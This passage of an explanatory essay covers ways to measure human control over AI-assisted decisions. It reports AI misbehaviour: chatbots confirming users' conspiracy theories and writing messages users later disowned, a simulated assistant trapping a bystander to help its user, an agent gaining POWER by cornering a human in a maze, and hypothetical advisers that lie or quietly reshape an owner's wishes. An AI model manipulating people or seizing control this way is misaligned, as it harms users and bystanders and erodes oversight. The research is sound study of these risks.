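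The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. An AI adviser could have much more influence on a decision made the same day than on one made the following year, unless people keep talking to it.

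These were conversations between strangers, with paid participants and at most a pound at stake, so we can't assume the same results for a presidential vote or a marriage. The researchers also chose which side the AI would argue and told it how to argue, so part of its influence was theirs. If some people use AI to persuade others, the people they persuade may lose control even though humans as a group do not.

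### What happens in ordinary conversations

People also ask AI systems to make choices for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the risks of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They say that a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come first, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

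Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

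The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent romantic messages that the AI wrote for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI confirmed, and most of these users went on believing them.

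These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 conversations a day. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they could count harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, which is what we would expect if people whose values had changed didn't notice.

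The figures for potential are a weaker guide to harm. A patient who relies on a doctor also risks being misled, as the researchers point out, but relying on a good doctor is sensible. The AI raters also made mistakes, and the study covers only one company's product.

Asking people whether they are satisfied won't find these cases either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted distorted beliefs. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was because the models changed, the users changed, or different users chose to leave ratings.

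### Varying what people want

One way to repair the measures is to vary what the owner wants instead of what they ask for. Whether this works depends on how the adviser gets the owner to ask for project 1. One adviser might falsely say that the other three projects have been cancelled, so the owner asks for project 1 but would still prefer another. Another might make the owner want project 1. The table shows how much information the funded project carries about whatever we vary. The manager is obedient in both adviser cases.

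| What varies | Anticipating manager | Adviser who lies about the options | Adviser who changes the owner's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What the owner wants when they send it | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| What the owner wanted before talking to the adviser | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

We can detect the lie by varying the owner's current wishes, because the owner would ask for project 1 whichever project they preferred. To detect the second adviser's influence, we have to vary what the owner wanted before the conversation.

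But earlier wishes aren't always better. Suppose the owner wanted a school, then read good evidence that the town needed a hospital more and changed their mind. Measured against their original wish, getting a hospital would look like a loss of control. We therefore need an account of which values are the owner's own before we can choose a starting point.

In Sharma and colleagues' partial account, values are the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, and each person has to discover these for themselves. This makes values hard to identify from outside. Regret is some evidence that a choice went against someone's values, but people who never realise that an AI misled them won't regret the choice. The fading effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are also inconclusive, since people can forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

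### Requiring an informed choice

We could instead count a choice as control only if the person would still make it after learning the relevant facts. A researcher could test this by correcting any false claims and letting the person choose again. The owner who thought three projects had been cancelled would then switch to the project they wanted, so their first choice would not count as control.

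This repair needs less theory about a person's values because it takes their current wishes as given and uses them to decide which facts are relevant. This also means it doesn't detect the adviser who changed the owner's wishes, since that owner knows the facts and still wants project 1.

This approach also has trouble with advisers who mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, because the researcher would have to decide what counts as a fair selection. A correction can itself be persuasive. If an AI writes one with thirty claims, the person may change their mind because of the amount of information instead of its quality.

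### Measuring the AI's influence on the person

A third fix is to measure how much the AI affects the person, as well as how much the person affects the world. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations can influence its actions.

"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" bases its comparison on the fact that an agent and its environment each receive signals and send signals back. The agent's observations are the environment's actions, so the agent's plasticity is exactly the environment's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment. If Alice wins more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, so she has more ways to influence what Bob does.

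Because mutual information is symmetric, they use *directed information*, which respects the order of events. Measured from the start of an interaction, plasticity is

Plasticity = max [I(O₁; A₁) + I(O₁, O₂; A₂ | A₁) + …]

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the agent's observations, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the actions that follow them. Each term measures how much information the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what earlier actions provide. We take the maximum over the environments we want to consider. Abel and colleagues extend the formula to any stretch of time.

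For the fund, the observation is the adviser's recommendation and the action is the owner's instruction. Suppose the adviser recommends each project equally often, the owner is equally likely to want each project whatever the adviser recommends, and the manager follows the owner's instruction. We can then calculate how much the recommendation influences the instruction, and how much the instruction adds to what we can predict about the project from the recommendation alone.

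| How the owner decides | Adviser's influence on the instruction | Owner's further influence on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the recommendation | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows it half the time, otherwise follows their own wish | 0.45 bits | 1.55 bits |
| Ignores it | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The owner who always follows the recommendation still has 2 bits of empowerment in the original sense, but these figures show that the adviser is making the decision.

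Each row adds up to 2 bits because a choice among four instructions can't carry more information than that. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same periods can't add up to more than a ceiling set by the length of the periods and the number of possible actions and observations. An agent can get around this limit by alternating between the two, for instance by listening to advice for a while and then acting.

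If an adviser always recommended project 1, its influence would go undetected. A recommendation that never varies carries no information, so both figures are zero even if the owner would have followed any recommendation. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is always zero in an environment where nothing happens by chance. Their definition allows a researcher to address this by considering several advisers the owner might have had. In practice, a researcher could randomly vary the recommendation and see whether the instruction changes, much as Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to different conversations.

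A harder problem is that plasticity includes every kind of influence. Suppose the owner wants to fund whichever project the town needs most, and an honest adviser reports which one that is. The owner follows the report every time, so the figures are the same as for a manipulated owner. We also shouldn't try to reduce people's plasticity to zero, because a person whose observations never affected their actions couldn't use anything they learned.

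Abel and colleagues suggest measuring influence on an agent's policy instead of its actions, and this variation could help. An honest report of the town's needs changes the owner's instruction but not their policy of funding the greatest need. An adviser who persuades them to stop following that rule does change their policy. But a good teacher might also change someone's policy, and an adviser who lies about the town's needs might leave the owner's policy unchanged.

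We can therefore calculate plasticity without deciding which values are the owner's own, whereas varying the owner's earlier wishes requires that decision from the start. Calling the influence "manipulation" still requires deciding which values were the owner's own, or which ways of changing them are acceptable.

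## Whether control can be divided into shares

An outcome often depends on how several people's choices combine, and it may then be impossible to say how much of it each person controls. Control may therefore not divide into shares that add up to 100%, as ownership does. People often talk as if it did, for example when they ask what percentage of control AI systems now have.

Two small cases show why it is difficult to divide control into shares. In both, a human and an AI each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, without seeing the other's choice. In the *approval case*, a project gets money only if both choose 1. In the *staircase case*, each has a switch for the same light, and the light is on if their choices differ.

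### How much each choice explains

Engineers have a similar problem when they want to know which inputs to a computer model cause most of the uncertainty in its result. They measure the uncertainty by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. In the approval case, if we score the outcome as 1 when the project gets the money and 0 when it doesn't, the mean is 1/4 and the variance is 1/4 × (3/4)² + 3/4 × (1/4)² = 3/16.

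The *first-order effect* of a choice is the share of the variance that it explains by itself. If the human chooses 1, the project's chance of getting the money is 1/2, and if the human chooses 0, the chance is zero. Both figures are 1/4 away from the mean, so their variance is 1/16, which is a third of the total. The AI's choice explains another third. The last third is an *interaction*, which depends on the combination of choices and doesn't belong to either alone.

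The *total effect* of a choice is its first-order effect plus all the interactions it takes part in. We can also calculate the human's total effect by fixing the AI's choice and measuring the variance the human still causes. This variance is 1/4 if the AI chooses 1 and zero if it chooses 0. The average is 1/8, which is two-thirds of the outcome's total variance of 3/16. The AI's total effect is also two-thirds. The two effects add up to 4/3 because both include the interaction.

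In the staircase case, you learn nothing about the light from the position of one switch alone, so both first-order effects are zero. But if you fix one switch, the other determines the light, so both total effects are 1.

| | First-order effect of each | Interaction | Total effect of each | Sum of total effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Staircase | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

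Statisticians call these figures *Sobol indices*, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Song, Nelson and Staum write in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts often use first-order and total effects together because neither deals adequately with interactions. If we measured human control by first-order effects, the person at the light switch would seem powerless, although flipping the switch always changes the light. Total effects describe that person correctly, but they can't serve as shares because the human and the AI each have 100%.

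### The Shapley rule

The *Shapley rule* always produces shares that add up to 100%. It credits each choice with the extra variance that choice explains when we reveal the choices one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The Shapley–Shubik voting index applies the same rule to votes.

In the approval case, the human's choice explains 1/3 if we reveal it first and 2/3 if we reveal it second, which averages to 1/2. In the staircase case, it explains 0 if revealed first and 1 if revealed second, which also averages to 1/2. The Shapley rule therefore gives the human and the AI half each in both cases, even though knowing the human's choice alone helps us predict the outcome only in the approval case.

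The statistician Art Owen applied Shapley's rule to variance and showed that, for independent inputs, each input's share lies between its first-order and total effects. Plischke (2022) shows that the share is exactly halfway between them if the inputs interact only in pairs. When larger groups interact, each member gets an equal part of the interaction, so the share can fall below the halfway point. For example, if a light has three switches and changes whenever anyone flips one, each switch has a first-order effect of 0, a total effect of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3.

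Owen describes the Shapley rule as the only method that satisfies certain intuitively necessary criteria. The standard version has four:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two participants who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A participant who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If we add two totals together, each participant's share of the result is the sum of what they got from each.

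The first criterion assumes there is a total to divide, which is what we wanted to find out. The second makes the rule split interactions equally. That may be a fair way to divide a profit, but the wiring of a staircase light doesn't make the human responsible for half of the interaction.

### What a Shapley share leaves out

A Shapley share of variance also depends on how often people use their power. Suppose the human in the approval case approves 90% of projects and the AI still tosses a coin. The human's choice then explains 9% of the variance, the AI's explains 82%, and their interaction explains the remaining 9%. The human's Shapley share falls to about 14%, although they can still veto any project. If they always approve, it falls to zero. This is the exercise fallacy again, and we can avoid it only by replacing people's real probabilities with hypothetical ones, as the voting indices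 do.

Another difficulty is that AI systems react to people. Suppose the AI decides alone whether to fund a project, and the human then signs whatever it decided. The AI's decision and the human's signature each predict the outcome perfectly, so whichever we reveal first explains all the variance. Each therefore gets a Shapley share of 1/2, even though the human only signed. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that these shares can't separate the effects of interaction from those of dependence between inputs. Sobol indices are also hard to interpret when inputs depend on each other. It would be better to vary the human's choice at random and treat the AI's reaction as part of the system.

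For the fund, the table shows how much the owner's instruction explains about whether project 3 gets the money, assuming all four instructions are equally likely. We treat the noisy manager's dice as the other participant. For the anticipating manager, we treat the owner's wish as the other participant and vary it separately from the instruction.

| Manager | Human holdings | First-order effect | Total effect | Shapley share |
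|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | 90% | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Noisy, ignores some instructions | 90% | 36% | 60% | 48% |
| Noisy, misreads some instructions | 90% | 36% | 100% | 68% |
| Scrambled | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anticipating | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed manager has no score because the outcome never varies, so we would have to divide zero by zero. A system that had completely stopped responding to people would therefore produce a missing value instead of a warning.

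Given any instruction, both noisy managers fund each project with the usual probability, so their choices look identical from the outside. The first ignores the instruction 40% of the time and picks at random. The second always reads the instruction but sometimes slips one, two or three places down the list. For any given slip, a different instruction would have led to a different project, so the instruction interacts much more with the random draw. This makes the owner's Shapley share 20 points higher with the second manager, although the owner has the same ability to influence which project is funded with either one.

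To apply the rule, we must also choose which total to divide. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024) point out that different totals lead to different allocations, and Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) contrast totals used to explain a single prediction with totals used to describe a whole dataset. In the approval case, suppose we want to explain one year in which the human refused and the AI approved. The project's chance of getting the money fell from 1/4 to 0. The Shapley rule attributes a fall of 0.375 to the human and a rise of 0.125 to the AI. As shares of the change, these are 150% and −50%. They add up to 100%, but a negative percentage and one above 100% don't make sense as shares of control.

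### When either choice would have been enough

Suppose one approval is enough to fund a project, and both the human and the AI approve. If only one of them had refused, the project would still have got the money. Neither made a difference individually, although together they did. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

The table shows who could have changed the result by choosing differently.

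| Human's choice | AI's choice | Both must approve | One approval is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Either of them | Neither |
| 1 | 0 | Only the AI | Only the human |
| 0 | 1 | Only the human | Only the AI |
| 0 | 0 | Neither | Either of them |

If we gave each person who could have changed the result 100% of the control, the total would be 200% in some rows and 0% in others. With fair coins, the total would average 100% under both rules, but only by coincidence. In the staircase case, it would always be 200%.

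Overdetermination is common wherever people build in backups. Suppose a human operator and an AI monitor would each shut down a power station after the same alarm. A researcher who removes only the operator, or only the AI, finds that the station still shuts down. Both results are correct, but a company that relied on them could wrongly conclude that it needs neither the operator nor the AI.

One response is to measure the operator and the AI as a pair. The pair has complete control over the shutdown, but we then can't say how much of that control the human has. The Shapley rule gives them half each, provided we know that the station would keep running if neither acted.

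Another response is to look at a wider range of cases. If the AI misses one alarm in 100, the operator makes a difference in 1% of alarms. That percentage is small, but the company hired the operator for those alarms. This seems the most useful of the three responses for questions about AI oversight, because it depends on how often the AI fails and whether people could still step in when it does. An average that weights every alarm equally would hide both factors.

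### POWER with several agents

POWER, which measures how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals, was originally defined for one agent. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner extend it to several agents. With everyone's strategy fixed, a player's POWER is how well that player could do, on average across their possible goals, by choosing the best action against the others' strategies.

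The main result is a proof about *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so one player can gain only if others lose. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least that number, and to exactly that number only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where everyone is responding as well as possible to everyone else.

We can check this with the staircase light. Suppose the human gets one point if the light is on and the AI gets one point if it is off. If both toss coins, each expects half a point and neither can change that by playing differently, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1. If both always choose 0, the light stays off and the AI wins. The human could win by switching to 1, so the human's POWER is 1. The AI wins by continuing to choose 0, so its POWER is also 1, and the total is 2 even though only one point can be won.

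The human's mistake counts twice here because the human could correct it and the AI can exploit it. As players improve, such mistakes disappear and the total falls. Stavrianos and Turner take this as a sign that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter.

A commenter on the post found it odd that total power is higher when everyone plays badly, and suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. A reply called this misleading because it would force a constant total on a quantity that doesn't have one. The reply is right about the light, because when both players always choose 0, the human would have a 50% share of the power but lose every round.

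The players' total POWER is therefore fixed only when their interests are completely opposed and everyone plays well. People and AI systems will usually have some interests in common. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that if all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as in that player's best case. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, claims only a partial result for such games.

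The suspicion can't be right for every way of playing, because sharing a goal doesn't give people power if they can't coordinate. In the approval case, suppose the human and the AI both want the project to get the money, but both have settled on 0. Neither can get the project funded by switching alone, so each has a POWER of zero, even though each would have a POWER of 1 if the other switched.

Turner later added a warning that the post treats reward functions as if they specified an AI's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works. The theorem still holds, but it is harder to apply to a real AI system whose goals nobody has written down.

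### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, looked for conflicts over POWER between a simulated human and a simulated AI with statistically unrelated goals. They put both in a maze with 31 open squares. The human first learned the best policy for each of many goals in an unchanging environment. Harris and Suo then froze those policies and let the AI learn its best response to them, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than people.

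They calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and used the correlation to check whether positions that were good for one agent were bad for the other. A correlation of 1 would mean their POWER always rose and fell together, and −1 would mean one always fell as the other rose.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
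| Long (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the human tended to have less POWER where the AI had more. Forbidding the agents from sharing a square reduced the conflict at the short horizon, because it gave both agents a reason to avoid standing next to each other. It had the opposite effect at the long horizon, where the AI had most POWER in positions that let it trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this option appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

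The results in the column where the agents can share a square are less natural than they look, because they depend on rewards that are based on where *both* agents are. Those agents can walk through each other, so the AI can't restrict where the human goes. If the human cared only about their own position, the AI's position would not affect the human's POWER and there would be no conflict to measure. The corridor is better evidence, because there the AI can stop the human from moving.

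The human in the experiment also never adapts to the AI, which makes the human easier to exploit. Even the strongest correlation is far from −1, so some positions were good or bad for both agents. Power in the maze was often contested, but one agent could sometimes gain power without the other losing any.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Conflicts over control can also arise between people when an AI helps only one of them. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied this in simulated grids with a *user*, whom an AI assistant tries to help, and a *bystander*, whom it ignores. Each person is trying to reach a goal square, but they aren't competing, since both can stand on the same goal square at once.

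The assistant has no access to either person's goal. The researchers trained it to maximise one of four estimates of the user's influence or choice: an approximation of empowerment, how widely the user's final positions vary, how many positions the user can reach, or how unpredictable the user's final position is. All four estimates assume the user moves at random.

In one grid, boxes block the user's way and the bystander has to use a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did, because nothing in its objective rewarded this.

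The bystander lost influence under all four objectives in this grid, and in three other grids where the assistant had different abilities. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than the assistant that could do both, but harmed the bystander about as much, so the bystander's loss was not just a transfer to the user. Another assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and used this ability more often as training went on.

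The July 2026 version of the paper also tests generated environments. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Earlier versions give different figures. Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if the bystander has less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random.

These percentages aren't estimates of how often the problem would occur in a home or hospital. The program that generates the grids starts the user in a place with few ways out, puts boxes next to them, and makes sure the bystander can reach their goal. The user therefore has a lot to gain from the assistant, and the bystander has something to lose. But the wide range shows that the problem isn't limited to a few carefully designed grids.

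The paper also gives a condition that guarantees a loss for the bystander. Suppose the assistant takes actions that help the user and harm the bystander more often than a random assistant would. The bystander ends up worse off if this extra harm is greater than anything they gain from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, if the assistant blocks the hallway five extra times and the bystander loses 0.2 bits each time, they lose 1 bit in total. If they gain 0.4 bits in other ways, their overall loss is 0.6 bits. The condition mostly just adds up gains and losses, but it is a reason to look at bottlenecks, where one action can affect everything someone does afterwards.

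One fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts that differed only in the positions of the goals and of the keys that people had to collect first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached their goal more often.

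However, the user reached their goal less often with the joint assistant than with one devoted to them alone. In one layout that the paper examines in detail, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the user's loss is acceptable, since that depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

Adding up empowerment also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which gets harder as the number of bystanders grows. A sum can also favour very unequal results. For example, 9 bits for the user and none for the bystander gives a higher total than 4 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power would rank the equal split higher if we applied it to these figures.

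The experiments show that a single figure for "human control" can hide one person's loss. If the user gains 3 bits and the bystander loses 2, the human total goes up, although the bystander can do much less than before.

### What a percentage of human control could mean

A statement such as "humans have 60% of the control" could have at least three meanings.

A measure could compare human control with control in a *reference world*, such as the world before AI or a fund with an obedient manager. By this standard, the noisy manager leaves the owner with 60% of the gain from choosing, measured by POWER, but 32% of the empowerment. The percentage can exceed 100% if people gain control, and the human and AI percentages don't have to add up to a fixed total. It is also easy to manipulate the result by choosing the reference. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, an assistant that harms the bystander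 less than a random one does would look helpful, even if the bystander would be better off with no assistant.

The percentage could instead be the human's control divided by the sum of the human's and the AI's control. The two shares then always add up to 100%, but only because of the division. If the human and the AI have 2 bits each, the human's share is 50%, and it is still 50% if both fall to 0.02 bits. The human share can also fall without people losing any control, if AI systems gain control over things that nobody controlled before.

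Influence has something like a fixed limit in one case. If a human and an AI respond only to each other, one's plasticity is the other's empowerment, so the ceiling that Abel and colleagues prove for a single agent also limits the sum of the influence that the two have over each other. The sum can be lower than this ceiling, and it is zero if the two ignore each other.

Finally, the percentage could be a *Shapley share* of the variation in an outcome. That share depends on how we count the participants. For the light with three switches, the human's share is 1/3 if two AI systems control one each of the other switches. If one AI system controls both, the human's share is 1/2, although the human's switch works the same way.

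All three percentages also depend on which outcomes we count. Suppose the fund's owner used to choose one of four projects and one of 16 building contractors. The owner still chooses the project, but the manager now chooses the contractor, from 64 candidates. The owner can also now set six yes-or-no options for the layout of the annual report, which used to be fixed. The first two percentages in the table are based on bits of empowerment, and the Shapley share gives each outcome equal weight.

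| Outcomes counted | Compared with the past | Compared with the AI | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Project and contractor | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| Project, contractor and report layout | 133% | 57% | 67% |

With all three outcomes included, the owner now has 2 + 6 = 8 bits and the manager has 6. In the past, the owner had 2 + 4 = 6. The owner has lost the choice of contractor and gained some control over the appearance of a report. Depending on the row and column, this counts as a loss of three-quarters, no change, or a gain of a third.

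Weights could correct for the triviality of the report. The owner has complete control over the project and none over the contractor's report. If the project counts nine times as much as the report, the Shapley rule gives the owner a 90% share. But that figure comes entirely from the weights, so two people who agree on every fact about the fund could still disagree about the owner's share.

The comparison with a reference world is the most useful of the three for monitoring whether people are losing control, as long as the list of outcomes and the reference world stay the same from year to year. It can show that people have lost the choice of contractor even when the AI's gain is unknown. Reporting each outcome and each group of people separately would also keep a gain in control over report layouts from cancelling out a more important loss.

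## Estimating control in institutions and AI deployments

In the fund example, we can calculate how much control the owner has because we know what each manager would do with every instruction. Nobody knows this about a government or a deployed AI system, so researchers have to estimate control, either from records of what people wanted and what happened, or from experiments that change something and measure the effect. Political scientists have worked with such records for decades, and their disputes show how hard it is to get a clear answer.

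### Whose preferences shape US policy

The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). Gilens and his team collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed policy change. For 1,779 proposals, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution (the 50th percentile) and near the top (the 90th). They also recorded which side 43 major interest groups took, and whether the government made the change within four years.

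Gilens and Page then used *regression*, a method that finds the combination of predictors that best matches the outcomes. Each predictor gets a coefficient, which shows how strongly the outcome moves with that predictor when the others stay the same. Bashir (2015) reprints the results in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*:

| Predictor | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three in the model |
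|---|---|---|
| Support among average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Support among the affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Position of interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinions of average citizens predict policy fairly well on their own, but add almost nothing once the model includes the other two predictors. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get the policies they favour only because the affluent happen to favour them too, which Barry would call luck.

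Like Dahl's M, the regression compares how likely a change is at different levels of support. But the regression compares different proposals, whereas M compares two possible futures for the same proposal, so anything else that differs between popular and unpopular proposals can distort the regression's result.

### Influence or coincidence

Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. Their levels of support for the 1,779 proposals correlate at 0.94. If two groups always agreed, no record of decisions could show which group the government was following. Gilens and Page attributed part of the agreement to survey errors that affect both groups alike, and their correction lowered the correlation to 0.78.

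Bashir looked at the 185 proposals on which average citizens and the affluent were on opposite sides. Average citizens got the outcome they preferred 47% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affluent nearly always win. *When Do the Rich Win?*, a conference paper by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2016), also finds that the rich win more often than the middle class when they disagree, but not significantly more often.

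However, a group can win often without having influence. About 67% of the 1,779 proposals failed, so someone who opposed all of them would have won that often without affecting anything. Bashir notes that average citizens were more likely to prefer the status quo when the two groups disagreed. Some of their wins may therefore be proposals that would have failed anyway.

Bashir also argued that the regression is unreliable when two predictors are so similar. He simulated a world in which average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent. The method still estimated their influence as practically zero in over 20% of the simulated datasets.

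Gilens replied that this result came from the way Bashir built the simulation. Bashir had kept only the 5% or so of his generated datasets that matched certain features of the real data, and those datasets had unusually weak links between citizens' preferences and policy. He had also turned the outcome into a yes-or-no variable in a way that shrank all the coefficients. Without these two steps, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave an estimate near zero.

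Gilens's reply answers the simulation well, since similar predictors make estimates less precise but don't bias them towards zero. But it doesn't settle whether he and Page corrected the survey errors properly, and a later analysis found that their results depend heavily on that correction.

In another exchange, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens 2015) separates a group's influence over policy from *congruence*, the match between policy and what the group wants. An owner who happens to want project 1 has perfect congruence with the fixed manager but no influence over it. Gilens had found that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the difference in congruence is small. According to Enns, giving middle-income people the same success rate on those proposals would have changed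 only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the proposals in the data.

This is useful to know if we care about how well policy suits people, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the middle class and the affluent started to want different things.

### How looking only at disagreements can mislead

Gilens's earlier work separated the income groups by using only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these proposals, policy seemed to depend only on what the affluent wanted. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* that this restriction produced *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

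A made-up example with four proposals shows how this can happen:

| Proposal | Who likes it more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rich | 20% | 30% |
| B | The rich | 40% | 40% |
| C | The poor | 60% | 25% |
| D | The poor | 80% | 35% |

Within each pair, 20 more points of support among the poor go with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But the best-fitting straight line through all four proposals is flat, because the proposals that the poor like more also start from a lower chance of adoption. A researcher who ignored the pairs would therefore conclude that support among the poor makes no difference.

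Enns finds the same pattern in Gilens's data. He also shows that the method gives strange results for other groups. One study using it found that policy moved against women's preferences, and applying it to political parties suggests that the US government ignored both Democrats and independents for over two decades.

This doesn't prove that the government responds to the poor. When Enns simulated a world in which policy followed only the affluent, his corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as the 0.30 it gave them in a world where both groups had equal influence. He concludes that these data can't show whether policy responds to a particular income group.

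Enns therefore treats the public as a single group and compares it with interest groups, whose positions differ enough from public opinion to be analyzed separately. In this model, the coefficient is 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups, which suggests that both matter about equally. The scale differs from Gilens and Page's, so these figures aren't comparable with theirs. The result is also only an association, so politicians might follow public opinion, but they might also persuade the public to support what they already planned to do.

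In the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?* (2026), which includes replies from Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman questions how much this changes politically. He points out that proposals are still more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than others do, which sounds close to the usual view that the rich have more influence.

Enns replies that this may not benefit the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of them supported a cut in Medicare spending, compared with 6% of the poor. Under the pattern Gelman describes, that difference made the cut more likely to pass, even though most of the affluent opposed it.

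They agree that the data don't cover the truly rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, and Enns notes that two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might together earn about that much. A commenter on the blog adds that surveys ask only about policies already under discussion. If very wealthy people decide which policies those are, as the commenter suspects, they could have a great deal of influence that no regression on survey questions would detect. The AI assistant that hides a project from the board presents the same problem.

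We can't conclude from these data that average citizens have no influence, or determine how much they have.

Researchers would have even more trouble estimating control with AI systems trained to do what people want, because the people and the AI would rarely disagree. If a regression has two predictors with correlation r, the number of decisions needed for a given precision is proportional to 1 / (1 − r²). That factor is about 2.6 when r is 0.78 and about 50 when r is 0.99. If the correlation between what people and an AI system wanted were 0.99, a researcher would need about 35,000 decisions to match the precision that Gilens and Page got from 1,779.

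### Usage figures

The easiest data to collect about AI show how much people use it. Anthropic, for instance, said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's engineers controlled only the other 20%.

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed measures fail to distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, he argues, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, because the AI might be doing valuable work for them. Similarly, measuring the share of payments made wouldn't distinguish between our five fund managers, who all make 100% of them.

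A usage figure can also stay the same when the kind of supervision changes. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, contrasts autocomplete with groups of coding agents. A programmer using autocomplete can read each suggestion before accepting it. When many agents work on the same code at once, people may lose track of what is happening, even if they could understand any one agent. AI might write 80% of the code in either case.

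Low usage isn't necessarily reassuring either, since an AI system that only draws up the shortlist for a hiring committee still has agenda control.

Krueger suggests combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. He also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. Self-reports have the same weakness that Sharma and colleagues found in user ratings, since people can be satisfied with conversations that mislead them. Predictions are harder to fake, but they don't measure control on their own. For example, people can perfectly predict what the fixed manager will do without having control over it.

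### Planting errors for reviewers

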